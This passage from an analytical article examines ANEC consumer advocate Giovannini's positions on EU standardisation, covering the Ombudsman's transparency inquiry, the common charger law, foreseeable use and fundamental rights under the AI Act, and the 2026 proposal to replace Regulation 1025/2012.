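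In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work in detail, as the EU's Court of Justice had required in 2016. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers. But the Commission rejected the expert-group rules, arguing that rules on conflicts of interest would shut out companies that provide AI systems, whose expertise the committee needs. It also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

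The point about expertise is fair, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret. A company's engineer could sit on the committee and still declare who pays them. By the time a standard is cited, the public can no longer influence its content. Outsiders can comment during the public enquiry, but they don't learn from it who wrote the draft or which objections the working group has already rejected.

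The secrecy also means that the public has to rely mostly on ANEC's own account of what it achieved. Its representatives can read the working documents but are not supposed to share them outside the bodies involved.

Anjinho was not fully satisfied with the reply either. In a letter of 30 April 2026, she asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

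She closed the case on 25 November 2026, finding no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of their standards, and was working to involve civil society more. She encouraged it to press the bodies to be more transparent and made other suggestions, but these do not oblige the Commission to publish the names or the minutes.

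## Public talks and the arguments made in them

It is easier to credit Giovannini with her talks than with ANEC's committee work, though few of her exact words are on record. The record is mostly short summaries by ANEC or the standards bodies, plus one set of slides. She speaks for ANEC in these talks, so it is hard to tell which positions she shaped herself.

Her broadest talk was at a European Parliament hearing on 27 October 2022, for the 30th anniversary of the EU's single market. The committee on the internal market and consumer protection held the hearing, hosted by its chair, Anna Cavazzini. According to ANEC, Giovannini told the members that the single market needs confident consumers and should never put people in vulnerable situations. She thought standards could help make products safe by design, but only if the system for writing them was inclusive and they were backed by a strong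 law. Much of what she has argued since concerns those two conditions.

Her latest known engagement was the 2026 International Symposium of ICPHSO, the International Consumer Product Health and Safety Organization, on 9 and 10 September. The programme included sessions for regulators, retailers and suppliers, and a plenary on safe and accessible products. The plenary would have suited Giovannini best, but it is unknown which session she joined. It is also unknown what she said at an accessibility event of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, in December 2025.

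### How people really behave

On 17 November 2025, CEN and CENELEC held an event for their members and representatives of the EU institutions on making standardisation more inclusive. Giovannini sat on a panel with other speakers for societal groups and small firms. CEN and CENELEC report that she asked for standards to reflect real consumer behaviour instead of "idealized assumptions".

She had discussed a good example of this, the common phone charger, on 10 November 2022 at a seminar of Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament. The Polish member Róża Thun hosted the seminar. Giovannini reminded the audience that ANEC and other consumer organisations had been asking manufacturers since 2009 for one charger to fit phones and other devices. The many types on sale cost consumers money, and making and discarding them harmed the environment.

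The Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 allowed the Commission to require compatibility with a universal charger, but there was still no such rule in January 2020, when the Parliament voted by 582 to 40, with 37 abstentions, to call for mandatory rules by July. The Commission published its proposal in September 2021, 14 months after that deadline. In June 2022 the Parliament and the member states reached a deal that extended the proposal to more products, including laptops, keyboards and earbuds. The law has required a USB-C port on phones, tablets and similar devices since the end of 2024, and on laptops since spring 2026.

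ANEC drafted amendments, discussed them with the MEP leading on the proposal, and says that most of its suggestions got into the MEP's report. The member states also consulted ANEC informally on the labels. Giovannini (2023) attributed the Commission's proposal to "a decade of pushing by consumer groups and EP" in *The role of standards in meeting consumer needs and expectations*, her slides for a training session on 23 June 2023. The session was run by HSbooster.eu, an EU-funded service that helps research projects contribute to standards.

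At the Renew Europe seminar, held after the deal was done, Giovannini warned that its benefit would be lost if a device cost the same without a charger as with one. A common plug saves money and reduces waste only if people reuse the chargers they have. If buyers save nothing by leaving the charger out, many will take another one they don't need. She argued that the sustainable choice has to be the easiest one: available, affordable, attractive and convenient.

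The law only partly deals with this. New devices need a pictogram showing whether a charger is included and a label with the charging specifications. These help people choose, but they don't make a phone without a charger any cheaper. The Commission could later make selling devices without chargers the default, after an assessment. Giovannini was more optimistic in slides from June 2023, predicting that devices would "no longer be automatically sold with cables" and that this would reduce electronic waste.

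ANEC has since raised similar practical points about wireless charging. It told the Commission that charging can stop when a phone gets too hot, for example above 40°C, or when the wireless pad loses more energy than its power supply can make up for. It wanted the new standards to address such problems as well as compatibility.

### Foreseeable use in the AI Act

ANEC made the same argument about AI in June 2021, in comments on the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. The proposal relied heavily on a system's "intended use", which the provider defines. ANEC objected that this doesn't match real life and asked for the law to cover foreseeable use as well, meaning how people can be expected to use a system in practice. For example, a company might sell a chatbot as a homework helper while knowing that teenagers will also ask it about their health.

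The idea of foreseeable use comes from product safety law. The legal scholar Micklitz (2023), in *The Role of Standards in Future EU Digital Policy Legislation*, calls it the key to that law's success. Manufacturers have to allow for uses they didn't design the product for but could have foreseen. They can't escape liability simply by defining safe use narrowly and blaming customers who ignore the instructions.

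The proposal already covered foreseeable misuse, but ANEC thought this was too narrow. For example, someone who asks a homework chatbot about a headache is not really misusing it. Article 9 of the final act still uses the word, requiring providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of the intended purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". However, the act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, which covers much of what ANEC wanted.

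The bigger gap is in how systems are classed as high-risk, because most of the categories depend on the provider's intended use. ANEC saw the same problem in the EU's proposed machinery rules, and in July 2021 it asked for foreseeable use to count when deciding whether a machine is high-risk, especially for AI systems. These comments are ANEC's, and no source names Giovannini as their author.

### Fundamental rights in technical standards

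At the November 2025 event, Giovannini also called for safeguards so that harmonised standards "remain technical tools and do not set legal or ethical norms". ANEC had been arguing this for four years. In October 2021 it co-wrote the section on standards in a BEUC paper on the AI Act, which expressed doubt that technical standards could deal with fundamental rights. That December it published its own position, *The role of standards in meeting consumer needs and expectations of AI*, and presented it to JTC 21.

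The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, as EU law on ordinary products does. ANEC pointed out that this method is meant to get products onto the single market. It saw difficulties both in turning rights and values into technical specifications and in using the standards process to do it.

A standard for AI systems that screen job applicants can explain how to measure whether a system rejects women more often than men, but lawmakers and courts should decide which groups to compare and how large a difference is acceptable. If a standards committee picks a figure and the Commission cites the standard, a company that meets the figure is presumed to comply with the AI Act. A rejected applicant could still sue under discrimination law, but the committee would in effect have decided what the AI Act requires.

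ANEC and BEUC commissioned Micklitz's study with money from the Mercator Foundation and published it in July 2023. Micklitz thanked Giovannini and four other people for supplying information. The opinions are his own, but the study is not independent confirmation of the views of the two consumer organisations that commissioned it.

Micklitz argues that the EU extended its product method to digital technology assuming that the industrial and digital economies are comparable. For industrial products, safety and liability laws backed the standards. Even so, the French company PIP sold hundreds of thousands of unapproved breast implants between 2001 and 2010, which exposed weaknesses in both certification and liability. When he wrote the study, the EU had not yet updated its liability rules for AI. He also thinks consumer organisations are too weak in the committees, where they have "arguments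 only but no rights". He proposed and drafted an amendment to Regulation 1025/2012 that would set "red lines" on what standards may cover.

However, part of the study makes Giovannini's position harder to apply. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and Micklitz notes that consumer advocates have long questioned whether anyone can clearly separate law from technical matters. If they are right, saying that standards must stay technical is not enough, and someone has to decide for each requirement whether a committee can handle it.

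There is also a practical case for letting standards cover rights. The AI Act requires companies to deal with bias, human oversight and transparency whether or not a standard exists. Without one, each company decides for itself how much testing is enough, and the authorities have no common benchmark for checking that decision. Micklitz himself assumes that technical standards have no viable alternative and that writing them requires the AI industry's expertise.

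Accessibility, Giovannini's own field, shows that standards can help people exercise their rights. EN 301 549 does this for people with disabilities, and she presents it as an ANEC success in her 2023 slides. But lawmakers had already decided that public websites must be accessible, so the standard only had to specify how. The AI Act requires companies to look for bias in their data and take appropriate measures, but it sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable.

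ANEC's own work on AI standards has also dealt with rights and ethics. It supported a proposal in JTC 21 for a "trustworthiness framework" that would address ethical issues in a practical way, and in 2025 it asked for risk assessments based on people's rights. Giovannini made a similar point on World Standards Day, 14 October 2024, in a social media campaign that ANEC ran with CEN and CENELEC. CEN and CENELEC's *ANEC celebrates World Standards Day 2024* quotes her as saying that standards "should not overlook the societal implications of AI risks on consumers". She added that ANEC wanted strong safety, security and privacy standards to safeguard fundamental rights.

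This fits poorly with her call a year later for purely technical standards. The most likely explanation is that ANEC accepts standards that specify steps companies should take to protect a right, but not standards that define the right's scope. Encryption clearly belongs in the first group. A rights-based risk assessment is harder to place because the company has to judge what counts as a violation.

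ANEC wants the Commission to write common specifications if the standards fail. The Commission would have a better claim than a standards committee to decide questions of rights, because it answers to the Parliament, but it would still need technical expertise, much of which is in the companies. In its policy brief *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) warned that introducing such specifications in more laws before the EU had reformed its standards system could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. It added that the EU still had to resolve a copyright problem.

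### Help for consumer groups to take part

At the November 2025 event, Giovannini asked for waived participation fees, free access to drafts and better training. The national standards bodies in the audience could make some of these changes themselves. She also called EU and EFTA support for umbrella groups such as ANEC essential, though ANEC has an obvious interest in that support.

In her slides from June 2023, Giovannini reported that ANEC had 65 experts in CEN and CENELEC committees, while business had more than 125,000, or about 1,900 for each ANEC expert. Commission grants to the four Annex III organisations totalled about 4 million euros a year. She valued the standards system at between 10 billion and 100 billion euros.

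The contrast is striking but rough, because many of those business experts presumably work on things like pipe fittings, where consumers have little at stake, and the 65 don't include consumer representatives in national committees. The estimate of the system's value is also little more than a guess if the top of the range is ten times the bottom. A better sign of the problem is that only 29 of the 34 countries had nominated someone to ANEC's General Assembly, even though doing so takes much less work than following a technical committee.

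Under the national delegation principle, each national body should listen to its country's companies, authorities and consumers and then settle on one position. This is reasonable because if ANEC also had a vote, some consumers would count twice, and trade associations could ask for votes too. Giovannini presented public funding as a way to complement and reinforce the principle by helping weaker groups take part at home and at European level. Her argument is tactful and makes sense, since the principle works only if consumers are represented in the national committees.

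BDI, the federation of German industry, wanted to preserve the strengths of the current system and make targeted improvements, much as ANEC did, according to its paper *Revision of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 on European Standardisation* (2025).

Free access is more difficult for the standards bodies because, as Micklitz points out, CEN and CENELEC depend on copyright income. They would probably lose little income by giving drafts to a few consumer groups, but could lose much more by making finished standards free for everyone.

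### The revision of Regulation 1025/2012

The Commission announced the revision of Regulation 1025/2012 in January 2025 and published an evaluation of the regulation that July. In September the European Commission (2025) asked for views on making the standardisation system faster, more responsive to policy and more inclusive, "especially for SMEs and startups". It presented its proposal for a new law to replace the entire regulation on 6 October 2026, slightly later than planned.

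EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) sets out the main changes. The Commission wants clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, and expects the whole package to cut average development time from six years to four. Common specifications would become a "targeted fallback measure". Other standards organisations could help with urgent or highly specialised work, and companies could use interim documents to support conformity while the full standard was being prepared.

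The proposal partly meets what Giovannini asked for in 2025. It would give European and national standards bodies stronger duties to ensure that civil society, small firms, academics and public authorities can take part effectively, and it would add transparency requirements. But a duty to include consumer groups doesn't by itself fund their experts' time.

Free online repositories would give everyone access to standards developed under EU law, following rulings by the Court of Justice. This seems to go further than ANEC's request, which CEN and CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* describes as controlled, read-only access, with versions in several languages and in machine-readable formats. However, access to finished standards does little to help a group that wants to change a draft.

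Other parts could make ANEC's work harder. ANEC had warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness, transparency or quality. If companies can rely on interim documents, some products may reach the market before consumer groups finish commenting on the standard. ANEC might also have to follow work in more organisations with the same small staff.

ANEC also wanted a permanent multidisciplinary team inside the Commission to assess standards in place of the HAS consultants. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation among the proposal's main features. The centre might take on this assessment. The changes the Commission announced include no obvious counterpart to Giovannini's safeguard against standards that set legal or ethical norms.

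Adach's organisation, OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, welcomed the proposal. Small businesses were less satisfied, although the Commission had specifically promised to help them. Their association, SMEunited, complained that the proposal risked reducing small firms' role to supporting EU legislation, according to EUbusiness's *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). On 3 December, SMEunited, Small Business Standards and a builders' federation published the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). It welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of small firms.

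The proposal is before the Parliament and the member states, which can still change it. Until they adopt a new law, Regulation 1025/2012 stays in force, and ANEC keeps its status and funding under it.
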